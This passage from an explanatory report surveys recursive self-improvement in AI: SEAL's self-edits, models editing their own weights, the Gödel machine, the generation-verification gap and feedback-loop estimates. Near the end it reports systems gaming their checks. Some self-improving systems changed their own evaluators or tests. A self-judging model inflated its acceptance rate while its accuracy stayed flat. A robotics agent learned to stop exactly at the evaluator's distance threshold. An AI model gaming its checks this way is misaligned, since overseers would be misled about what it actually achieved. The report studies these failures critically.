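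Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, though, and voting would not remove a flaw they all share. The subliminal learning experiments also weaken this reply, because an overseer who only read the training answers would have missed the traits that passed to the student. The overseer would have to check the student's behaviour on many other inputs, and perhaps its internal workings.

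## SEAL and models that choose or write their own weight updates

In STaR and ReST-EM, a language model writes solutions and a fixed program selects which to train on. SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), leaves more of the learning procedure to the model. Given new material, such as a passage or a puzzle, the model writes its own training data or picks the settings for its own fine-tuning. This output is called a self-edit, and an outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that improve its performance.

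### One round of SEAL

Suppose a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry, and the model should later answer questions about the bridge without seeing the passage. A self-edit might restate the content as "Before 1932, people crossed by ferry." One round of training works like this:

1. Draw a context $C$ (the passage) and a test $\tau$ (questions about it, with reference answers).
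2. Have the current model, with weights $\theta_t$, write several self-edits from $C$.
3. Inner loop: for each self-edit, fine-tune a separate copy of the model with a LoRA update.
4. Test each copy on $\tau$ without the passage. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better than the current model, and 0 otherwise.
5. Outer loop: discard the copies, and fine-tune the current model to write the self-edits that earned a reward. This gives $\theta_{t+1}$.

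The last step is ReST-EM applied to self-edits instead of solutions. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable. The outer loop maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SE}\,\sim\, p_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\, r(\mathrm{SE}, \tau, \theta_t)\,\big]$$

The weights $\theta_t$ appear twice because the same model writes the self-edit $\mathrm{SE}$ and learns from it. MAML would differentiate through the fine-tuning to find weights that learn well, whereas SEAL treats the reward as a constant, so its outer loop trains the model only to write better self-edits.

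The second $\theta_t$ is also why rewards from earlier versions of the model become outdated. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a correct answer earns the same reward whichever version of the model wrote it. In SEAL, the reward measures what a self-edit does to one set of weights. Suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 4, and a self-edit adds 4 to it. On an early model with the weight at 0, this cuts the error from 4 to 0. On a later model with the weight at 3, it raises the error from 1 to 3. Training the later model on the early model's reward would reinforce a harmful change, so SEAL writes and tests new self-edits with the current model in every round.

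### Learning facts from a passage

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions. For the self-edit, a prompt told the model to list implications of the passage. The test had 974 questions about 200 passages that played no part in training. The model learned either from one passage at a time or from all 200 together, and then answered without seeing them:

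| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, no outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Almost half of the rise from 33.5 to 47.0 percent came from training on implications, before any outer loop. Two rounds of the outer loop, each on 50 passages, added the other 7.3 points, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. When the model learned from all 200 passages together, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. SEAL beat training on data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by 0.7 points in the first column, or about seven questions.

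The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the outer loop. With no outer loop, a prompt to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4 percent accuracy, better than SEAL's headline result, and a prompt for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3 percent. In an example from the paper, the self-edits became longer and more detailed during training, so the outer loop may partly have trained the model to write more. The outer loop still raised accuracy with all five prompts that Zweiger and colleagues tried, reaching 55.6 percent with the rewriting prompt. They report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points, but their table shows a gain of only 2.5 points for the long-list prompt.

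SEAL's updated copies perform better, and the outer loop also changes the learning procedure by changing how the model turns a passage into training data. The evidence that the model became better at improving itself is the rise from 39.7 to 47.0 percent with the same passages and update rule. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the outer loop also changed the copies' starting weights. Fine-tuning the original model on the trained model's self-edits would separate the two effects. Zweiger and colleagues mention a version with separate teacher and student models, which would make this easy.

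### Choosing settings for ARC puzzles

In the second experiment, the self-edit was a short list of settings for test-time training. Given a puzzle's demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion weights, chose which kinds of transformed puzzles to add to the training data, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to compute the loss on all tokens or only the answer.

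The outer loop ran once, on 11 puzzles with 15 self-edits each. Zweiger and colleagues then had the model write five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5 percent) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20 percent) without the outer loop. In-context learning solved none of the puzzles.

These scores are weak evidence about performance on ARC in general, because Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that this small model could solve with well-chosen settings. A configuration designed by people, with the same settings for every puzzle, solved all of them. The outer loop may therefore have taught the model one good default, which an ordinary search could also find, rather than how to choose settings for each puzzle. Within those limits, the rise from 20 to 72.5 percent is evidence of an improver gain.

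### Forgetting and cost

SEAL's inner loop normally starts afresh for each passage. To test whether self-edits could accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a stream of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after every update. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually over eight updates but didn't collapse. The outer loop rewards only performance on the current passage, so it doesn't discourage self-edits that erase earlier knowledge. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that lower accuracy on earlier passages.

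Each reward also takes a lot of computation. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but scoring a self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions requires 750 such runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

The outer loop also needs questions with reference answers for every training passage, so it can't run on text without them. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context. The reward would then depend on how good those questions were.

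### Letting the model design its self-edits

People wrote the prompts that set the form of SEAL's self-edits, and the choice of prompt made a large difference. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, 2026) had the model write its own instead. In each round, Qwen3-8B produced five templates, each with an instruction for turning a passage into training text and a set of training settings. It filled in every template three times for each of 50 passages, and the outer loop then trained it to produce templates and texts like those that had worked best. The update rule, next-token prediction with LoRA, stayed fixed.

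Using only its own weights, the model did about as well as with SEAL's "implications" prompt. A second version, which also had an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, did better. Its accuracy peaked at 45.1 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for SEAL's rewriting prompt in the same setting. The archive started with SEAL's own best and worst templates, so part of the second version's advantage over the first may have come from human examples.

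In both versions, the templates quickly became similar. Cheong and colleagues found that the archive made the search more robust for a while but could also speed up this loss of variety. This may be because the outer loop reinforces the winning templates while they keep appearing in the prompt. Cheong and colleagues suggest explicitly rewarding novelty.

The model took over more of its learning procedure here than in SEAL, which supports the claim that a model can change how it learns. The evidence for an improver gain is weaker, because the model's choices beat only a mediocre human template.

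### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

In these systems, gradient descent still changes the weights. Takehi and colleagues at MIT did not use it in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems, traced the loops to a direction (a particular pattern of activations) in the weights of two layers, and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights. The Russian business site Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

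| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Far more answers now finished, so the scores could rise this much without the model learning any mathematics. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and achieved no significant gain. Xataka's *Una IA ha hecho mejor a otra IA con un método inesperado* concludes that the method works only if there is something to remove.

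Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, suspects Astra could do this only because its training data included earlier experiments in which people made such edits. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports his view and adds that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. The work has not been peer reviewed, but the MIT group published its full logs, prompts and code, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, so others can try to repeat it.

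This experiment supports only the claim of better performance out of the three, and only for Qwen. Astra's weights stayed the same, and neither model became better at learning.

### A model that edits its own weights

Two weeks later, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its own weights to edit. The paper is a preprint, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

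A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model can then use Python to read and change the weights of a copy of itself, but gradients and optimizers are blocked. It can run the copy up to 20 times, either to record its activations or to compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems with the same random seeds.

In one early session, 80.5 percent of the practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96 percent of those that finished were correct. The model therefore looked for whatever kept its answers from ending. It averaged its activations over answers that finished and over answers that didn't, and took the difference as a direction $u$ of length 1. It then weakened that direction in the matrices $W$ through which a layer writes its output:

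$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

For example, let $u$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and let a layer's output be $(10, 5)$. The part of the output along $u$ has length $0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the edit subtracts $0.5u$, which leaves $(9.7, 4.6)$. The part along $u$ now has length 9.5, and the part at right angles to $u$ is unchanged.

The model first tried this in layers 56 and 48, near the end of the network, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but its tests mostly showed harm. It then moved to layer 8, estimated the direction from 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5 percent of it. All three tests favoured this edit, so the model submitted it. On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, a barely significant gain.

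### Eight sessions with a final check

For the next sessions, Fan and colleagues added a check. Before the model submitted an edit, the program tested it on 256 problems that the session couldn't access, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw. They report the first eight of these sessions, which differed only in their random seeds:

| Session | Edit | Change in the check | Change on the 490 held-out problems |
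|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one bias by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points, not significant |
| 2 | Reverse and enlarge one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Change a decay rate in one layer or nine, then withdraw | +0.2 points each | not tested |
| 8 | Raise the same bias as in session 1 by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

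Session 8 produced the rise from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Five of the eight sessions ended without a submission, as did two earlier ones under a slightly different set-up. The average gain across the eight sessions was 1.4 points, counting sessions without a submission as zero.

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be luck, but the check predicted them poorly. It gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although session 1's edit did almost nothing and session 8's was the best of all. It scored session 2 higher than both. One possible reason is that the check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final test allowed 16,384.

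The best edit was also very simple. Linear-attention layers carry a memory forward from token to token. According to the model's explanation, the higher bias makes this memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. With the edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, slightly more than the rise in accuracy. As with Astra's edit, the gain may come mostly from finishing more answers. Testing both versions with a higher token limit would help settle this.

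### Why the gains did not stack

Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use, meaning the original model with the latest submitted edit, only rises over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so session 8's edit replaced session 2's instead of building on it. The three submitted edits happened to come in order from worst to best, which would occur one time in six if the order were random. If sessions 2 and 8 had swapped places, the model in use would have got worse.

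The edited model also never did any editing, and the model's way of finding edits was the same in session 8 as in session 1. This experiment therefore supports the claim of better performance, this time for the same model that found the edit, but neither of the other two claims. Researchers could test for an improver gain by having the original and edited models work on the same set of weights over many sessions and comparing the edits they find.

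### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Three smaller models from the Qwen3.5 family failed the same task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model with no weights it could change. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights. Its edited versions solved nothing in 17 tests, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect the damage to its performance on the others. The edit it submitted cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

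Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence for this is thin when models edit their own weights. Each smaller model had only one complete session. The 27-billion-parameter model also had only one complete session with the same token limit, and it withdrew its edit, as the smaller models had. It succeeded in sessions with a lower limit, where tests ran faster and it could try more ideas.

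A second task compares the models more evenly. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of each model with strong noise, so that the copy solved no problems, and told the model only that some values were corrupt. The three smaller models failed to repair their copies. The 27-billion-parameter model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. The model then capped extreme values in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones.

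The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the held-out problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. It also recovered most of its accuracy on image tasks, which played no part in the repair. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have brought the copy to 55.0 percent on the held-out problems, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had to add extreme noise to break the model. Noise less than a third as strong barely affected accuracy. The undamaged model did all the reasoning, so the test doesn't show that a damaged model could repair itself.

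## Whether the improvement could continue without limit

Most of the loops described so far slowed or stopped within a few rounds. Whether a better design could continue without limit depends on what "without limit" means. It could mean improving without human input, without ever reaching a ceiling, or at a growing rate.

Improvement "without limit" could mean that it needs no human input, has no ceiling, or never slows down, and none of these implies the others. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without any human games, but no program can do better than perfect play in Go. Human science has no known ceiling, but it depends on people throughout. A process can also keep improving forever while slowing down.

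### Adding up the gains

Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some score, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20, however many rounds there are. If the first gain is $g$ and each gain is $r$ times the previous one, with $r$ below 1, the total approaches

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

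If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches a limit of 100 points. If the ratio is 1, every round adds 10 points, so the total grows without limit at a constant rate. The gains increase from round to round only if the ratio is above 1.

Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. If the gain in each round is 10 divided by the number of the round, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and their sum eventually passes any number. But progress becomes very slow. The total passes 20 in the fourth round and takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 100.

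The length of each round also matters. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the previous one, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker claim that AI progress could speed up without more people or chips.

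### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in the 2000s, is a theoretical program with no permanently fixed learning procedure. One part of it works on tasks while another searches for proofs. People supply axioms that describe the computer, the environment and the program's own code, along with a utility function, which measures success. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

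$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $U$ is the total utility from then on. For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and solves 10 problems an hour. A rewrite would raise this to 12, but takes 100 hours to install. The machine would solve 10,800 problems with the rewrite and 10,000 without it, so the rewrite is worthwhile if the search would find nothing better. With only 500 hours left, the totals would be 4,800 and 5,000, and the machine should leave its code alone.

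A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that changing now is better than waiting. The value of waiting includes any better rewrites the machine might find later, so this requirement rules out small gains that would block larger ones. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite is the best possible one relative to the machine's axioms and utility function.

Requiring a proof before each rewrite protects the machine against harmful changes but doesn't guarantee progress. If the machine never finds a proof, it stays as it is. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites would help. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change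 is an improvement. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite.

Practical systems test changes to themselves instead of proving that the changes are improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, keeps or discards new versions according to their scores on coding tests. Running tests is much easier than finding proofs, but a change can pass the tests by luck or by exploiting a flaw in them.

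Zhang and colleagues also revive an argument by John von Neumann. He noticed that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have evolved into more complex ones. He suggested that an automaton above a critical level of complexity can produce others more complex than itself. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models, which a model would cross once it could simulate its own workings well enough to choose useful changes, and they think current models are still below it. This is only an analogy so far, since nobody has a measure of this complexity, and organisms became more complex through selection by an outside environment.

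### Knowledge that takes computation to reach

A system can also improve by working out the consequences of information it already has. The number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes computation. Similarly, the rules of Go determine the best moves in every position, and AlphaGo Zero used those rules to become skilled at the game without learning any other facts about the world.

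A language model's weights can also imply answers that the model doesn't usually give. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of beginning its answer with A and a 0.4 probability of beginning it with B. After A, it is equally likely to use either of two endings, and after B it always uses the same one. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an answer with a probability of 0.3, although the answer beginning with B has a probability of 0.4. A search over whole answers would find the one beginning with B, and distillation could then train the model to give it directly.

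In mathematics this source never runs out in principle, because the axioms imply infinitely many theorems. But the remaining theorems may take more and more computation to find, so progress may not be steady even without a limit.

### What self-generated data can teach

The usual objection is that a model's own outputs contain no new information about the world. Information theory makes this precise. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $D$ the training data and $D'$ the text that the trained model writes. If the world influences $D'$ only through $D$, then

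$$I(W; D') \le I(W; D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model trained before an election can write a million articles about it, but none of them will reveal who won.

The inequality applies only while the loop is closed. A software test, a laboratory experiment or a user's correction brings in information from outside, though the amount can be small. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits on average if 1 percent of attempts succeed.

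The inequality also ignores the computation needed to work out what follows from existing information. The factors of 8,051 add no information to the number itself, but knowing them saves someone who needs them the work of finding them. The objection therefore applies to what a closed loop can learn about contingent facts, such as election results, but not to how good it can get at reasoning from facts it already has.

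### The no-free-lunch theorems

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) raises another objection. It proves that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples. Suppose a learner sees three photographs and the labels of two of them, each "cat" or "dog". Whatever those two labels are, two of the eight possible labelings fit them, one with "cat" for the third photograph and one with "dog", so every learning rule is right half the time on average. This seems to imply that no outer loop can find a learning procedure that is better overall, only one that is better at some tasks and worse at others.

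But the no-free-lunch theorems give equal weight to every possible labelling, including those unrelated to the pictures. In real tasks, similar pictures usually have the same label. An outer loop can exploit regularities like this as long as future tasks share them with its training tasks, so the theorems don't set a ceiling on improvement at the tasks people care about. They do rule out a procedure that is better at everything, which fits VeLO's failure on models much larger than those it was trained on.

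### The loop at the top

In most of these systems, people design the outermost loop and it stays fixed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this prevents sustained improvement for two reasons. A loop that suits one kind of task may fail on another. STaR, for example, needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it is of little use for learning fine motor skills. A system can also outgrow its loop, as an athlete outgrows a beginner's training plan.

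One reply is that agents could take over parts of the loop by judging their own abilities, planning what to learn next and evaluating how well the learning went. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, chose its own next tasks and did better than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts, but its method for learning each new skill stayed the same. A later system, Hyperagents, can modify both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes the modifications, according to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

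Adding more loops still leaves a fixed outer loop, because something has to decide which changes survive. But a fixed outer loop doesn't necessarily limit improvement. Natural selection has followed the same simple rule for billions of years, and it produced brains that learn. How far improvement can go depends on whether the fixed loop can reach better procedures and distinguish them from worse ones.

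DiscoRL's search space excluded planning ahead. One AI researcher who commented on DiscoRL also doubted that its small steps would lead to unlimited innovation. He pointed to alternatives such as evolutionary search and language models that write code. A language model can replace a whole algorithm at once, so it doesn't need every small change to help. However, the language model in RLDiscover got stuck on one task until people restarted the search.

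A system could also replace the test it uses to decide which changes to keep, but this is riskier. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard for checking the changes. In an experiment not among the 90 studies, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while their true accuracy stayed at 20 percent.

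### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a measure of how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. The model $f$ writes many answers to each question, judges them, and trains on those it accepts. If $J$ is the average accuracy, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{filtered}}) - J(f)$$

where $f_{\text{filtered}}$ stands for the model's answers after the filter. The method needs answers that vary in quality, verdicts that favour the better ones, and training that reproduces the filtered answers closely. If the accuracy of the trained model is within $\varepsilon$ of the accuracy of the filtered answers, the gain from one round is within $\varepsilon$ of the gap.

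Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It then accepts half of all its answers, and 64 percent of those are right, so the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers is 24 points. Suppose training then makes the model write only answers that it accepts. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the next round adds nothing, because the model accepts everything it writes and the gap is zero, although 36 percent of its answers are still wrong.

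Real loops are less extreme, but the gap closes quickly in them too. Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families of 2024 and found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on model size. The answers also became less varied over those rounds. The smallest models generally had no positive gap to begin with, even when they got a fair number of answers right. Most models also failed to improve themselves on tasks that depend on recalling facts, as we'd expect from the information argument.

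These results leave some room for further improvement. With some ways of checking answers, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining computation, so a larger model may improve more before it stops. The gap was also larger when a more capable model did the checking. But extra pretraining and a better checker both come from outside the loop. To keep improving alone, a system would have to get better at judging answers as well as writing them.

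### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analyse a loop with no outside feedback in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their main version, the model scores each answer by the probability it already gives that answer, and training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answer, which they call sharpening.

If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, perfect sharpening changes these to 1, 0 and 0. If the first answer is right, accuracy on this question rises from 50 to 100 percent. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 30 percent to zero. Sharpening therefore helps only if the model's most probable answers are usually right, and it can go no further once each of those answers has a probability of 1.

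Finding the favourite may also take a lot of sampling. Huang and colleagues prove that, for methods that learn from samples of the starting model, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's likeliest answer to question $x$. An answer with a probability of 0.4 turns up once in 2.5 attempts on average, but one with a probability of 0.001 turns up once in 1,000. Long answers usually have very low probabilities, even when they are the likeliest ones. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can avoid some of this cost by exploring as it trains.

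The ceiling in this theory is fixed because the starting model supplies the scores throughout. In practice, training on easy questions might also change which answers a model scores highest on harder ones, and the next round could then make the model more likely to give those answers. The theory doesn't establish whether they would be correct. An external verifier would provide a better training target than the model's own scores.

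### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Although single loops tend to stall, AI development as a whole might still speed up, because companies keep adding new methods, data and chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this wider loop. They define algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvements.

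The outcome depends on an elasticity, $E$, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when $A$ rises by 1 percent and all outside inputs stay the same. In the simplest version, $dA/dt = A^E$. Starting from $A = 1$, this gives:

| Elasticity | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 2 | Growth in percentage terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | slows down |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | stays constant |
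| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite | speeds up |

Even in the first row, $A$ has no ceiling. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because new ideas get harder to find. Automation alone doesn't change this. If AI systems did all AI research but each improvement made the next much harder, progress would continue without people, but it would still slow down.

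Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the AI loop. They assume that 1 percent more research effort produces 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency in the long run, since both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and find that 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least 1 percent, so a full point would have to raise it by about 15 percent.

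The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the roughly 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025, this is 9 percent per point. Each 1 percent of extra research effort would then lead to about 0.56 percent more through better AI, then 0.32 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. On these figures, AI more than doubles the effect of outside effort, but progress would still slow down if outside effort stopped growing.

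Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is rough. Fourfold is probably too high, and METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers. Twofold would mean about 4 percent per point. But the 9 percent is an average. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that ran internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models,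 which can buy more chips and so strengthen the full loop.

### Temporary acceleration

Feedback strong enough to speed up progress may not stay that strong. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other stage. Some components also have limits. For example, software that uses half of a chip's computing power can at most double its efficiency.

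Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this into a reproduction number, similar to the one for infectious diseases:

$$R_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, $\chi$ is the share of that boost that remains after testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

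In one of Burtsev's examples, capability $x$ runs from 0 to a limit of 1 that depends on the current approach to research, and $\sigma$ is $2/(1-x)$. If $\chi a$ stays at 4, the reproduction number falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $x = 0.75$. The acceleration therefore ends by itself unless a new idea moves the limit.

Fast progress is poor evidence of compounding. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers and chips speed up progress but also bring harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. It can exceed 1 for a whole industry even when no company reaches 1 alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's, the combined number is 1.1.

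### Language models as the outer loop

In some recent systems, a language model proposes changes, runs experiments and decides what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude models and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and choosing well between research options is only part of running a research programme.

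Few studies have tested whether such a loop gets better at improving things. Of the 90 studies in the audit by Chen and colleagues, 26 claimed a better improver, meaning the part of the system that proposes changes. Nearly all of these reported some comparison, usually a favourable one. But only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting systems with the same budget, which is the comparison with a twin from the start of this report. (A language model did much of the coding for the audit and made many mistakes where people checked it, but a person coded the improver comparisons independently.)

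Without such a comparison, a rising score may only mean that the system has become easier to improve. The score can also rise by luck. If a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference and keeps each one that sets a new record on a noisy test, it will keep about four of them on average.

The properly controlled results are mixed. MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improver, gained 7.2 points with the revised version and 4.9 with the original, which is direct evidence that the revision made the improver better. In STOP, a program that improves other programs also revised itself, which helped when the underlying model was GPT-4 but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² made a similar comparison between a research agent that the system had discovered and one that people had designed. After three runs each, the agents scored 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, a result AIDE² describes as inconclusive.

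To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat this test over many generations and find that each new improver's advantage over the last one grows. A single comparison like MetaRSI's can't show this. In ECG-RSI, which revises the way it produces training data, the gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points in three successive rounds. The second gain was 0.23 times the first, and the third was 0.13 times the second. If each later gain were also 0.13 times the one before it, all further rounds together would add less than 0.06 points.

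Human help can also be easy to overlook. In one robotics study in the audit, a loop accepted changes to a robot's skills only after they passed several tests. For every change it accepted, people had to make about two repairs to the surrounding software. Even so, the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted the robot's arm as reaching its target if it came within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.
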